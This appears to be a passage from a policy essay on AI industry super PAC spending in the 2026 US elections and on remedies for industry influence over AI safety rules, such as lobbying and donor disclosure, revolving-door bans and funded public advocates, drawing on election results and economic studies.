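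Stan puts the spending against Bores at more than $8.1 million and Public First's spending for him at about $15 million. Rogelberg puts the totals at $8 million against and $19 million for. Her figure for supportive spending is probably higher because it includes allied committees such as Dream NYC, which AI company employees helped fund. By either estimate, AI groups spent far more to help Bores than to stop him. He lost the June 23 primary to another state legislator, Micah Lasher, who got 39% of the vote.

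The simplest reading is that the industry targeted a candidate and beat him, but Leading the Future didn't say so. Its co-founder Josh Vlasto said only that it would keep backing candidates who support a national framework, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*.

Nathan Calvin, now general counsel of Encode AI, which campaigns for safety rules, thinks the attack on Bores backfired. He told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Bores has said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny.

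Adam Kovacevich, who runs the tech trade group Chamber of Progress, thinks both sides failed. He told Rogelberg that Public First had wanted to be able to say it elected a champion of AI regulation. In his victory speech, Lasher told the two AI companies that he wouldn't take his cues from either.

Calvin has a stake in his interpretation, and an obscure candidate who gets $15 million of friendly advertising would usually rise in the polls even without a backlash. But Public First was set up to counter Leading the Future, so much of that money might never have arrived without the attack. The two campaigns together may well have helped Bores, even if every hostile ad lost him votes. The claim that the industry beat him is also hard to establish, because Lasher was the expected winner and had $10 million of support from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. A single election doesn't provide enough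 evidence to separate these causes.

The effect on policy is clearer. Lasher co-sponsored the RAISE Act, supports a moratorium on new data centres and pledged to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores. Leading the Future spent $8 million and got one supporter of the law in place of another. It did keep out Bores, who had led the work on the bill and knew the subject well enough to do more than vote on it. That helps the industry, but much less than removing a vote for regulation would have.

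### Why win rates mislead

After the midterms the crypto super PAC Fairshake said it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, sorted the races by how close they were. Fairshake won 74 of 74 where its candidate was the clear or likely favourite, and 10 of 18 in competitive contests. (Her figures add up to 84 of 92, so one of the two counts is slightly off.)

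The overall rate is an average of the two kinds of race:

overall win rate = (share of races with a favourite × win rate there) + (share of competitive races × win rate there)

With White's figures, that is (80% × 100%) + (20% × 56%), or about 91%. If Fairshake had lost all 18 competitive races, it could still have advertised a win rate of 80%. Its win rate in the races that money might have decided was 56%, close to the 50% expected by chance. About half of the $154.5 million it spent backed losing candidates.

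Crypto groups spent against Sherrod Brown in two Ohio Senate races, which allows a rare comparison. After he lost his seat in 2024, Fairshake claimed that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate". In 2026 crypto groups spent $64 million to keep him from returning, about $24 million more than in 2024, and he won. He faced a different opponent, but the national mood had also changed, and that seems to have mattered more than the extra money.

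AI groups have counted wins the same way. In March, Leading the Future went "3-for-3" in its first Republican primaries, which nearly guaranteed three friendly lawmakers, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). One of the three, Laurie Buckhout of North Carolina, lost the general election in November.

In the two Texas races in that tally, Leading the Future's Republican affiliate spent $747,550 on Chris Gober and $511,025 on the other candidate. Both won more than half the vote and avoided a run-off, and Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* argues from this that the races were never close. But a big margin after the ads doesn't show how big it would have been without them. Ratings or polls from before the spending are a better guide.

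Spending in safe seats can also affect who goes to Congress, because the primary decides the winner. Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* (2026) reports that Leading the Future spent $1.1 million in Georgia on two Republicans who won their primaries in safely Republican districts. If those primaries were close, the spending may have determined who fills two House seats, whereas a gift to a safe incumbent in October can only buy goodwill.

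White classes a general election as competitive if the Cook Political Report, a newsletter that rates races, calls it a toss-up or leaning to one side, and a primary as competitive if the polls are close. White's *Election results* reports that crypto and AI groups got what they wanted in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats (91%), but that 28% of the money they spent on those primaries went to the losing side.

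### The general election

Leading the Future mostly stayed out of close races in the autumn. By late October, AI super PACs had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections, according to Sledge. Gage finds that Leading the Future's network entered three competitive races and lost them all: Buckhout's race, Aaron Flint's House race in Montana and Darline Graham's Senate race in South Carolina.

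Graham's race was the most expensive of these. Gage puts the spending at $3.2 million, based on the federal record. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, puts it at nearly $4.1 million for the primary run-off and general election together, and Stan puts it at $4.8 million. Graham lost to her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline" in advertisements.

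Backing Graham looked safe at first. When she won the Republican nomination in August, she was the heavy favourite, and no Democrat had won a Senate election in South Carolina since 1998, according to Axios' *Darline Graham wins South Carolina GOP Senate runoff* (2026). White's tracker uses Cook's Senate ratings from October 20, according to Citation Needed's *Elections*, so it counts money spent on her in August as spending on a competitive race. Sorting by late ratings can make early spending look riskier than it was.

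The safety groups had better results, but only with Democrats. The next table shows how candidates whom five AI groups backed or opposed in 2026, sometimes only in a primary, did in November. It includes only results that Gage and White name, and leaves out most of Leading the Future's safe seats. A group succeeded if its candidate won or its target lost.

| Group | Rules it wants | For a Democrat or against a Republican | For a Republican or against a Democrat |
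|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Lighter | 1 of 1 | 0 of 3 |
| Alliance for a Better Future | Lighter | – | 0 of 4 |
| Public First | Stricter | 4 of 4 | 1 of 5 |
| Tomorrow Together | Stricter | 6 of 6 | – |
| Guardrails Alliance | Stricter | 4 of 4 | 1 of 1 |

Groups on the Democratic side got the result they wanted 15 times out of 15, while those on the Republican side did so 2 times out of 13. The groups' views on AI made little difference. The two Republican-side successes were in Nebraska, where Senator Pete Ricketts held his seat against an independent, and in California, where Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat opposed by Guardrails Alliance, lost.

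The "11 for 11" record that Gage reports for Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance is less impressive than it sounds. Jon Husted of Ohio is on both groups' lists, so the record covers only ten people. Nine of them were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, and Gage also warns about the effect of that wave. Gomez's defeat is the only one the wave can't explain, so it would be the best place to look for an effect of the money.

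Public First's winning candidates included Scott Wiener, the author of California's SB 1047 and SB 53, who took a House seat in San Francisco. Most of the Republicans it backed lost, including Scott Singer in Florida's 25th District, where Leading the Future backed the Democratic winner, Jared Moskowitz. If the midterms were a referendum on AI rules, Moskowitz's victory would count as a win for lighter rules.

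### Were the results a verdict on AI policy?

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But many of the advertisements didn't tell voters that AI policy was at stake, and voters who didn't know that couldn't have been voting on it.

In Texas, Koltai found that Public First's affiliates had promoted a Republican, Carlos De La Cruz, and a Democrat, Colin Allred, with opposite messages about Trump and none about AI. The Texas Tribune found that the AI groups' other ads in the state also didn't mention AI. In Illinois, the AI and crypto groups' ads mostly featured promises to fight Trump and only occasionally alluded to their industries, according to Fortune (2026).

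Whether a candidate wins or loses after a month of ads about Trump, the result is weak evidence of how voters view preemption or safety audits. The choice of message is more informative, because it suggests that consultants on both sides didn't expect their clients' AI policies to change many votes.

Opponents can raise the missing subject themselves. The spending itself became an issue in Illinois, and Andrews made data centres an issue in South Carolina. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes an analysis that found Democrats ran ads against tech companies or data centres in more than 130 federal and governors' races. According to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), anger over data centres helped shape key races.

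Surveys differ on how much voters cared about AI. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Earlier in the year, Rogelberg reports, Blue Rose Research found that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance, though it had risen faster than any other. Interest may have grown by November. The exit poll also asked about AI and data centres together, so the 56% may include people who feel strongly about a data centre near their home but have no view on frontier models.

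Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres. That shows clear opposition to data centres, but someone who objects to the noise or the electricity bill doesn't necessarily support incident reporting.

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) tries to link the results to members' records. Of the 15 House Republicans it listed as defeated, it had rated 13 as AI "boosters". This would be good evidence of a link if far fewer of the Republicans who kept similar seats were boosters, but the article doesn't make that comparison. AI money had a bad election, but so did many other kinds of large donors, including Elon Musk and Vivek Ramaswamy, according to *'This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'* (Gioino, 2026).

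### Did the threat change anyone's position?

Kovacevich told Rogelberg that both networks were partly "sending a signal to other politicians". Leading the Future's signal was that anyone who pushes AI regulation without the industry's input becomes a target, while Public First's was that anyone who leads the push can count on support. If he's right, the defeats matter less than what legislators learned from watching the races.

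Most of the public evidence suggests that they weren't very frightened:

- Lasher had just watched Leading the Future spend $8 million against Bores, and he promised to regulate AI anyway.
- Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose AI bill died after a White House letter, attacked AI super PAC money in his campaign for the state Senate and won, Axios reports. He said he would keep working on the issue.
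- Governor Pritzker signed Illinois's safety law, audits included, in the month after Bores lost.

These people chose to speak or act in public, so they are probably braver or safer than average. Lasher and Fiefia had also committed themselves before the spending peaked. State officials may have less to fear from networks that spend most of their money on federal races.

New York's RAISE Act fits the idea of deterrence best in its timing. Governor Hochul signed a weakened version the month after Leading the Future announced its campaign against Bores. But the direct lobbying, California's new law and Trump's order explain her changes better than that threat does.

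It is just as hard to show that the hope of campaign money changes votes. Crypto groups spent about $1 million each on three House Democrats in safe or likely seats, all of whom had already voted for the industry's main bills, according to White's election-night guide. The money may have rewarded those votes, and other members may have noticed. But it could have influenced the three members' earlier votes only if they were expecting it.

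The cases that would matter most are invisible: the bill that a legislator never introduced because of what happened to Bores. A researcher could look for them by using members who are retiring, since a super PAC can't threaten someone who isn't running again:

effect of the threat = (change in support for safety bills among members seeking re-election) − (change among retiring members)

If support falls from 40% to 30% among members who are running again and from 40% to 38% among those who are leaving, the estimated effect is a loss of eight percentage points. But voters' opinions also weigh more on members who are running again, and in 2026 public anger at the industry pushed them toward support. That pressure could cancel out a real effect of the threat in the estimate. There doesn't seem to be a study of this kind on AI legislation yet.

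Leading the Future still has just over $20 million and says that "2028 will show who actually cares". Whether that frightens anyone depends partly on the group's record. White argues that Fairshake had power in Congress because lawmakers feared its dominance, and that Brown's return has weakened that fear. According to Stan, even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

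The pressure to change position after the election came from concern about voters rather than fear of super PACs. Two days after the vote, Trump's former press secretary Spicer, who is not a legislator, urged Republicans to write the president's AI accord into law before 2028, arguing that the party had lost ground with voters on AI safety (*Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*, 2026).

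## Choosing disclosure rules and counterweights

Most proposals for reducing industry influence over AI safety rules would make lobbyists and donors disclose more, or make former officials wait longer before lobbying. Others would strengthen the people who argue with the industry, such as government scientists and consumer groups. Researchers have tested some of these remedies in elections, utilities and finance, but apparently not in AI policy.

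### Positions and spending by bill

Federal lobbying reports give one total for all subjects, and filers don't have to state which side they took. Congress could fix both problems by requiring filers to state, for each bill they list, their position (support, oppose, seek changes or monitor) and the share of their total lobbying effort that went to it. If Anthropic had reported 20% for preemption in its report for April to June 2026, readers would know it spent about $390,000 on the subject.

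Some states already do this. Colorado's lobbyists declare a position on each bill, and companies that hire lobbyists in Wisconsin report how they divided their effort. There is no good evidence that such reports change policy, but they would disclose information that only the company has now. They would also take little extra work, since lobbyists already have to track their time to apply the 20% test. The reported shares would be rough guesses, but better than counting a hospital chain's whole fee as AI lobbying.

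The main objection to disclosure rules is that they could discourage people from exercising their right to petition the government. The Congressional Research Service's *The Lobbying Disclosure Act at 20* describes American lobbying law as a balance between that right and professional lobbyists' access. A small group might keep quiet if it had to disclose its opposition to a powerful official's bill. That is a good reason to exempt small spenders, but not companies that spend a million dollars a quarter.

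### Whether the 2007 law drove lobbyists off the register

Stricter disclosure rules are useless if people stop filing reports. Congress tightened the rules in the Honest Leadership and Open Government Act of 2007, after the Jack Abramoff lobbying scandal. Lobbyists had to report quarterly instead of twice a year and could face criminal penalties.

The number of lobbyists who took themselves off the register rose from 548 in 2007 to 3,627 in 2008, then fell to 1,467 in 2009, according to HuffPost's *Obama's Anti-Lobbyist Policies Not Pushing Lobbying Underground After All* (2010). Two watchdog groups first blamed the departures on President Obama's limits on hiring lobbyists, but withdrew the claim because most of the lobbyists had left the register before he took office.

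The dates fit the 2007 law much better than they fit Obama's rules, but they don't show that the people who left the register kept lobbying in secret. HuffPost's *No Less Lobbying, But Less Disclosure In Obama's First Year* reports that after the law passed, ethics lawyers urged anyone who might be lobbying to register. Some of those who left may never have needed to register, and others probably lost their jobs in the recession.

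Later evidence is more worrying. A Center for Responsive Politics study described by UPI (2013) found that 46% of the lobbyists registered in 2011 but not in 2012 still worked for the same organisation. The center concluded that much of the decline in lobbying "is not a decline at all", as Roll Call's *Lobbying Without a Trace* (2013) reports. Some of these people may have stopped lobbying, for example after a promotion into management. But Draca also found that unregistered former staff bring in about as much revenue as registered ones, a finding developed in *Shadow Lobbyists* (d'Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2023). Together, the two findings are moderate evidence that some lobbying moved off the register, though not that the 2007 law was the main cause.

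So Congress should change who must register before it requires registered lobbyists to disclose more. It could drop the 20% test and cover anyone a company pays to plan or make repeated contacts with officials. That would cover strategists and some chief executives, but it would also cover engineers who visit Congress a few times a year to answer questions. Setting a minimum number of contacts would exempt most of those engineers.

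Disclosure rules also need better enforcement. Sunlight Foundation's *Erring on the side of shady* (2014) quotes the US Attorney's office admitting, "We have no ability to know if somebody doesn't register." The foundation thinks the Justice Department isn't interested in enforcement. Draca found likely unregistered lobbyists by comparing lobbying firms' staff with the register, and a government auditor could do the same. Center for Effective Government's *New Report Finds that Lobbyists' Deregistration Peaked in 2008* describes a more modest proposal to give each lobbyist an ID number and a single form for past government jobs. Readers would no longer have to search old filings to learn that one of Anthropic's lobbyists had worked in the White House.

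### Records of amendments and experts' interests

Anthropic's requests could be compared with the final text of SB 1047 only because the company's letters are public. For most bills, the public can't tell who asked for a change. Legislatures could require a bill's sponsor to publish, with each new draft, the written requests and suggested wording that outsiders sent in.

Some existing rules require officials to disclose who influenced a draft law or regulation. Since 2023, the European Parliament has required the members who steer a bill to list the people and groups that gave them input. In the United States, a 1993 executive order requires agencies to identify the changes that White House reviewers requested in a draft regulation. A similar record in New York could show whether a trade group asked Governor Hochul to adopt California's wording before she proposed it for the RAISE Act.

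No studies support this remedy, and a company could easily evade it by making its request by phone. Legislators may also lose some frank advice, particularly from people who would have to criticise a powerful company. And a record of requests can't show which one persuaded the sponsor, who might credit a popular union for a clause that a company also wanted. The record would still give investigators dates and wording to work with, and keeping it would take little more than some staff time.

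Experts who advise legislators should also disclose their interests. The five industry-linked signatories that Casper and colleagues found did not disclose theirs. The House already asks witnesses about government grants and foreign payments, but not about shares in an AI company. A better form would ask about jobs, shares, fees and research funding over the past three years, with amounts. It should apply equally to a critic of safety rules who co-founded an AI firm and to a supporter whose grants come from an Anthropic investor.

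But disclosure can backfire. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimates were too high. When those advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and their listeners didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. Conflict statements may therefore help more if committee staff use them to choose a balanced panel instead of only printing them beside the testimony. Since so many AI researchers have some industry tie, the amounts and dates matter more than whether a tie exists.

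### Naming the donors

By April 2026, AI-linked super PACs had spent more than $2.8 million supporting at least seven congressional candidates in Texas (The Texas Tribune, 2026). Viewers of their ads saw names such as Defending Our Values PAC, which gets most of its money from a non-profit that doesn't name its donors.

The U.S. Senate's *DISCLOSE Act of 2026* (2026) would place new disclosure duties on corporations, unions, super PACs and other groups. Earlier versions of the bill would have required any group that spent more than $10,000 on election campaigning to name everyone who had given it $10,000 or more. They also covered transfers between groups, so that donors couldn't conceal their identities by passing money through a chain of non-profits. A law like this should reveal who gave most of the $24.3 million that Public First Action sent to its super PACs.

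The bill would leave two large gaps. First, earlier versions exempted donors who had forbidden a group in writing to use their money for campaigning, if the group kept that money in a separate account. Anthropic says its gifts to Public First Action carry such a restriction, so the group might not have had to name Anthropic as a donor. Second, the bill is about elections, so it wouldn't cover an advertisement by Build American AI that argues for preemption without mentioning a candidate. Congress could close the second gap by amending the Lobbying Disclosure Act to make coalitions name every large donor, not only those who help plan the lobbying.

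Opponents of donor disclosure have a serious argument, supported by two Supreme Court decisions. In 1958 the court let the civil rights organisation NAACP withhold its membership list from Alabama because its members faced violence and the loss of their jobs. In 2021, in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta*, it struck down a California rule that required charities to tell the state who their major donors were. The sponsors of the House version of the DISCLOSE Act reply in the bill's findings that *Bonta* "did not involve campaign finance disclosure", and that the court has called disclosure less restrictive than other limits on speech (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Their reply is strong for election spending but weaker for advertisements about policy.

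An AI engineer who gives money to a group that wants to regulate their employer has reason to fear for their job if the donation is made public. A high disclosure threshold would protect most such donors, and the law could exempt the rest if they show a real risk of retaliation, but neither protection would shield Andreessen or Anthropic from disclosure.

Lawmakers could also put the largest donors' names in the advertisement itself, as Massachusetts does. Several experiments have tested how voters react:

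- *A list and a news story.* Dowling and Wichowsky (2013), in *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?*, showed people an attack advertisement from an unknown group. People who then saw a plain list of the top five donors and their gifts supported the attacked candidate more. A news article that named the top donors had no apparent effect, according to Raw Story's *Disclosing donors hurts political attack ads but keeping them secret hurts worse* (2013).
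- *Groups and candidates.* Ridout, Franz and Fowler (2015), in *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors*, found that attacks by unknown groups worked better than attacks by the opposing candidate. Naming the group's donors removed this advantage. Groups with small donors did no better after disclosure than groups with large ones.
- *Different labels.* Dowling, Fowler and colleagues (2016), in *Examining the Effect of Disclaimer Options on the Effectiveness of Group Advertising*, showed 2,020 online participants an attack on a fictional state senator, with one of several labels at the end.

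The last experiment is the closest to a real policy choice. Every version of the advertisement lowered the senator's rating by more than one point on a five-point scale. He kept somewhat more support when the label named four large donors than when it said the group "does not disclose the identity of its donors". The second label, which some reformers have proposed for dark money groups, didn't weaken the attack.

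Dowling and colleagues conclude that a top-donor label is a viable way to reduce the effect of group advertising, but their results are weaker than that suggests. Legislators need to know how the top-donor label compares with the ordinary "paid for by" label, and the difference in votes between the two wasn't statistically significant. With roughly 290 people seeing each version, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect, but it gives no reason to expect a large one.

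AI campaigns also differ from the experiments. The donors in the 2016 test were invented, whereas some voters have opinions about OpenAI's president. Many AI-funded advertisements praise a candidate instead of attacking one, and none of these experiments tested praise. A label also has to name the original donors. Under a weaker rule, an advertisement by Think Big would name Leading the Future, and one by Jobs and Democracy would name Public First Action, and most viewers would learn nothing from either name.

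### What payroll records show about cooling-off periods

A federal official whose base pay reaches a set level ($172,400 in 2021) may not contact their former agency for a year after leaving. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) uses this threshold to find out how many officials care about a later job in industry. If they care, unusually many should earn just under the threshold and unusually few just over it.

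The researchers drew a smooth curve through the salaries at each agency, allowing for the clusters that normally form at the top of a pay grade. They then compared the number of people just below the threshold with the number the curve predicted. They found a significant excess, which economists call bunching, at 33 agencies, including several financial regulators. They estimate that 49% of staff at those agencies respond to the threshold, and that these staff give up $6,400 a year to stay under it. That is 7.4% of the average salary, but less than 4% of the salary at the threshold.

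Their best check uses the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), whose staff were exempt from the ban until 2014. SEC salaries bunched below the threshold only after the exemption ended, so a shortage of senior jobs can't easily explain the pattern. SEC lawyers above the threshold also brought more enforcement actions after the change, when they had less to gain from pleasing future employers. This is fairly good evidence that the prospect of such jobs had made them more lenient.

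The comparison between agencies is less convincing. Agencies with bunching impose fewer rules and less paperwork than the others, but they also have more independence and regulate better-paying industries. Kalmenovitz and colleagues adjust for many such differences, yet an agency could still write fewer rules because of what it regulates. Fewer rules also aren't necessarily worse for the public.

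*Closing the Revolving Door* (Gupta Governance Institute, 2023) correctly describes these data as covering 23 million employee-years, so someone who worked for ten years counts ten times. People often describe the data as covering 22 or 23 million employees, as Kalmenovitz and colleagues do in their own abstract, but the federal civilian workforce is only about two million.

To estimate what other rules would do, the researchers built a model of officials who weigh their government salary against future pay in industry. The results changed a good deal from one 2023 version of the study to the next:

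| | April | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies with clear bunching | 13 | 35 | 33 |
| Share of their staff who respond | 32% | 31% | 49% |
| Yearly pay given up | $4,000 | $11,000 | $6,400 |
| Leniency if the ban lasted two years | −2% | −0.11% | −0.5% |
| Leniency with no ban | Almost +3% | +1.3% | +1.7% |
| Leniency if it cost officials twice as much | – | −50.3% | −50% |

The July figures come from the version Kalmenovitz and colleagues presented that summer, and the last October figure comes from their plain-language summary, *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (2023). All three versions suggest that lengthening or abolishing the ban would make little difference. Officials can avoid a longer ban by holding their salaries down, and in the July version they gave up almost twice as much pay to do so. A two-year ban would also shrink the supply of recruits by 0.13%.

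Stricter supervision looks far more effective in the last row, but the 50% comes almost entirely from an assumption. In the July version, the expected cost of leniency to an official rises with its square:

cost = ½ × γ × leniency² × salary

Here γ (gamma) stands for how likely the official is to be caught and how much that would hurt. An official adds leniency until a little more would cost as much as it gains in future pay, which gives:

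leniency = gain from a little more leniency ÷ (γ × salary)

If the gain stays about the same, doubling γ must halve leniency, regardless of the payroll data. Supervision may work very well, but this model can't measure how well. The model also predicts that supervision would reduce recruitment by 3% to 4%.

Congressional staff also avoid the pay threshold that triggers their one-year lobbying ban. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* tracked all full-time congressional staff from 2001 to 2016 (*Journal of Politics*, 2025, according to PoliSciData's *Postemployment Ban Prompts Staff To Sort Into Lower-Paid Jobs*). More of them kept their pay below the threshold after the 2007 law strengthened enforcement of the ban. One senior staffer recalled a colleague turning down a raise, saying, "I don't want to get this extra lobbying ban."

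Staff who moved below the threshold were about two percentage points more likely to become lobbyists straight after leaving, compared with a normal yearly rate of 1.5%. They also brought in more revenue in their first year as lobbyists than those under the ban. This casts doubt on Bruce Cain and Lee Drutman's earlier finding that the 2007 law had slowed moves into lobbying. Cain and Drutman compared staff above the threshold with staff just below it, but some of those below it were there because they planned to lobby.

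The obvious fix is to base the ban on an official's duties instead of their pay. At CAISI, for example, it could cover everyone who tests a company's models, including junior engineers. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) similarly argues for restrictions that vary with the agency and the later job. The ban could stop a former tester from representing a developer before CAISI but let them take a job improving the developer's security.

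Restrictions could hurt recruitment more in AI than the payroll study suggests. Its recruitment figures are based on the assumption that workers respond to pay in about the usual way, but an AI researcher may earn several times a government salary in industry. Even a mild restriction might deter some researchers from joining, and CAISI has few people to spare.

### How state bans changed politics and policy

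State laws give clearer evidence of what cooling-off periods do. By the end of 2025, forty states had restrictions on former officials, which they had adopted at different times. *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2026) uses data from 1968 to 2022 to compare state legislators before and after each law with those in states that had no such law at the time.

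The laws do delay lobbying. Without one, 6.1% of departing legislators registered as lobbyists within a year, and a law reduced this by 3.9 percentage points. But the laws also changed elections:

| Outcome | Usual level | Change after a law |
|---|---|---|
| New candidates per race | 0.92 | −0.14 |
| Incumbents who run again | 78% | +3.7 points |
| Incumbents who win | 73% | +4.4 points |
| Candidates without an opponent | 31% | +9.4 points |

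An earlier version, summarised by the Cato Institute, had slightly smaller figures for the first two rows, 0.12 and 3.1 points. The drop in new candidates was largest among independents and moderates.

Fisman and colleagues explain this with a model of a career in three equal periods. A person runs for office if:

value of a term in office + value of the two periods after it > 3 × private-sector pay

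Suppose someone could earn $100,000 a period in business, or $150,000 as a lobbyist after holding office, and values a term in office at $40,000. Without a ban, one term followed by two periods of lobbying is worth $340,000, compared with $300,000 for three periods in business. If a ban forces them to spend the first period after office in business, the total falls to $290,000, and they don't run. A committed partisan who values office at $200,000 runs either way. A rule meant to reduce conflicts of interest could therefore leave voters with fewer moderates to choose from.

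The effect on candidates' quality is less clear. Fisman and colleagues expected the restrictions to deter abler people, but their results on education were mixed. *Jumping Without Parachutes* (Gamalerio and Trombetta, 2025) studies Italian laws that make former politicians wait before taking certain public posts or jobs in politically connected companies. Fisman and colleagues report that an earlier version of the paper found that politicians became better educated. They suggest that Italian state companies had provided jobs for politicians with few other prospects, while American lobbying firms want able ones.

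In *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?*, Law and Long (2012) give a mostly negative answer to the question of whether the bans improve policy. They studied electricity prices, which state commissioners regulate, from 1960 to 1996. If commissioners had been doing favours for future employers, prices should have fallen once a law made those jobs harder to get.

Industrial customers paid 5% to 9% less in the first four years after a law passed, and then the effect disappeared. Prices for homes and shops didn't change significantly. The temporary fall may be smaller than it looks, because industrial prices in these states were already 3% to 4% lower in the years just before the laws, though that difference wasn't statistically significant. Law and Long suggest that power companies eventually had to pass on rising costs, or found other ways to influence commissioners.

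They also traced 97 commissioners who left office between 1994 and 2005. Those barred by law from working on their old cases had served about three years less than the others and were 40 percentage points less likely to take a private-sector job. The sample is small, but the earlier *Revolving door laws and state public utility commissioners* (Law and Long, 2011) also found that commissioners under such laws had less expertise, which would be a problem for an AI office.

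Evidence from bond markets is more favourable to the bans. Brancaccio and Kang found that local governments issued simpler bonds after states restricted which jobs the officials involved could take later. Fisman and colleagues read this as a sign that banks had less influence. But Brancaccio and Kang (2025) warn that a simpler bond isn't always better for the government, because complexity can give it more flexibility in repaying.

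### Technical staff, public advocates and whistleblowers

Members of Congress often use lobbyists as "adjuncts to staff", a phrase Wirsching quotes, because lobbyists supply information that congressional offices lack. A House member can employ at most 18 full-time staff, and few offices have anyone who can judge a technical claim about model testing. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995.

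Rebuilding that capacity would be cheap. A hundred specialists at $250,000 each would cost $25 million a year, well below the $41.8 million that 11 technology companies and their trade associations spent on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026. AI safety institutes can do testing that legislative staff can't. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, for example, so legislators didn't have to rely on rival companies' accounts of the model.

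That example is encouraging, but it doesn't show that better information leads to better laws. Public experts can also depend on the industry. Many come from AI companies or hope to join one. Where testing is voluntary, an institute may also lose access to a developer's next model if it annoys the company. Legislators could reduce this dependence by giving institutes a legal right to test and a multi-year budget.

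Public-interest groups need money to take part in technical proceedings. California's utility regulator reimburses consumer groups that make a substantial contribution to its decisions, and utility customers ultimately pay. In 2014, Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller found that state commissions allowed power companies lower returns when a consumer advocate took part. States that fund advocates may be tougher on utilities anyway, but their study is still some of the best evidence for any counterweight.

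An agency writing audit standards for AI could pay for expert testimony in the same way. Choosing whom to fund would be harder than it is for electricity, where customers mostly want lower bills, because the public disagrees about how much AI risk to accept. Companies would object to funding their opponents, and officials might favour groups that agree with them. An independent panel could award the grants and exclude groups that get much of their income from companies the standards would cover.

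Whistleblowers can supply evidence that a company's private findings contradict what it tells legislators, which neither lobbyists nor outside experts have. California's SB 53 protects employees who work on safety risks if they report a serious danger, and it requires the largest developers to set up an anonymous reporting channel. The law doesn't protect everyone who might see a problem, but a federal bill introduced in 2025 would protect more people.

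The best evidence on whistleblowing comes from financial fraud. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found in 2010 that employees exposed a larger share of them in health care than in other industries. Whistleblowers in health care can often claim part of the money the government recovers, so incentives seem to matter as well as protection. Fraud is a crime, but a company may break no law by releasing a model that its staff think is dangerous, so an AI law has to protect reports of danger even when nothing illegal has happened. Companies reasonably worry about leaked trade secrets, and security details could help attackers. Sending reports to a government office first would reduce most of these risks.

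### Rival lobbying

Companies and donors that favour safety rules already provide a counterweight that no legislature had to create. Part of the case for it is that corporate clients account for 82% of the lobbyist–client pairings on AI, and safety groups would have had far less to spend in 2026 without Anthropic and its employees. Baumgartner's study of 98 issues suggests that money is less decisive when both sides have some. The tobacco companies kept a "united front" for decades, and a large dissenting company might have shortened the delay in regulation.

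Rival companies also know enough to correct each other, which gives legislators better answers for free. If Meta's lobbyist says that a safety framework would take a year to write, Anthropic's lobbyist can point out that Anthropic has already published one.

But rivals check each other only where their interests differ. Suppose two groups of companies lobby over how strict a rule should be, and nobody is paid to represent the public. On a scale from 0 to 10, one group wants a 2 and the other wants a 5, and legislators split the difference at 3.5. If a well-informed public would want an 8, the second group's lobbying brings the rule closer to that, but it also makes a 5 look like the strict end of the debate. If the public would want a 2.5, the second group does harm, because it moves the rule from half a point too lenient to a full point too strict.

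The money also makes safety groups dependent on their donors. Anthropic's two gifts make up as much as 40% of what Public First Action is known to have raised by late July 2026. The two currently want much the same rules, so the group has no evident reason to hide a disagreement with its donor. If Anthropic's commercial interests changed, the group might have such a reason, because Anthropic could decline to give again, as Greg Brockman did with Leading the Future.

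Election spending is the weakest form of this counterweight. Many of the ads never mention AI, and Wieder, reporting for the Los Angeles Times in June 2026, found some so generic that they seemed almost machine-written. The ads may help elect friendlier legislators, but they don't give voters another view of AI. When two networks each spend more in response to the other, candidates can also become more dependent on AI money, whoever wins.

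The Campaign Legal Center wants to end this kind of contest by letting governments limit election spending by companies and billionaires. The limits would treat Anthropic and Andreessen alike, but they would require the Supreme Court to reverse itself or the states to ratify a constitutional amendment, so they can't help with the bills now before Congress. In the nearer term, the center proposes better disclosure and stricter enforcement of the rule that super PACs must act independently of candidates.

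Rival lobbying corrects an imbalance between companies but also deepens the dependence on industry money. On present evidence, it is worth having as a stopgap, mainly because the contest in 2026 would otherwise have been much more one-sided. Legislators should still treat a group funded by Anthropic as they would one funded by Meta, and not assume it speaks for the public. A safety group could earn more trust by limiting any one company to, say, 10% of its budget, accepting only multi-year gifts, and publishing their terms. Donations from AI companies' employees and investors should count towards the limit, because otherwise the same interests could fund the group under other names.

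### The remedies ranked by evidence

The ranking reflects how well studies in any field show that a remedy works as intended. It isn't an order of priority, because an inexpensive rule that provides missing information may be worth adopting before anyone has tested it.

| Remedy | Strength of evidence | What supports it | Main cost or objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year cooling-off period | Strong for delaying lobbying; weak for improving policy | State legislators; electricity prices and municipal bonds | Fewer new and moderate candidates |
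| Bans based on duties, not pay | Strong that the pay loophole exists; the repair is untested | Payroll records from agencies and Congress | Harder recruitment |
| Paid public-interest advocates | Moderate | Utility commissions | Deciding who speaks for the public |
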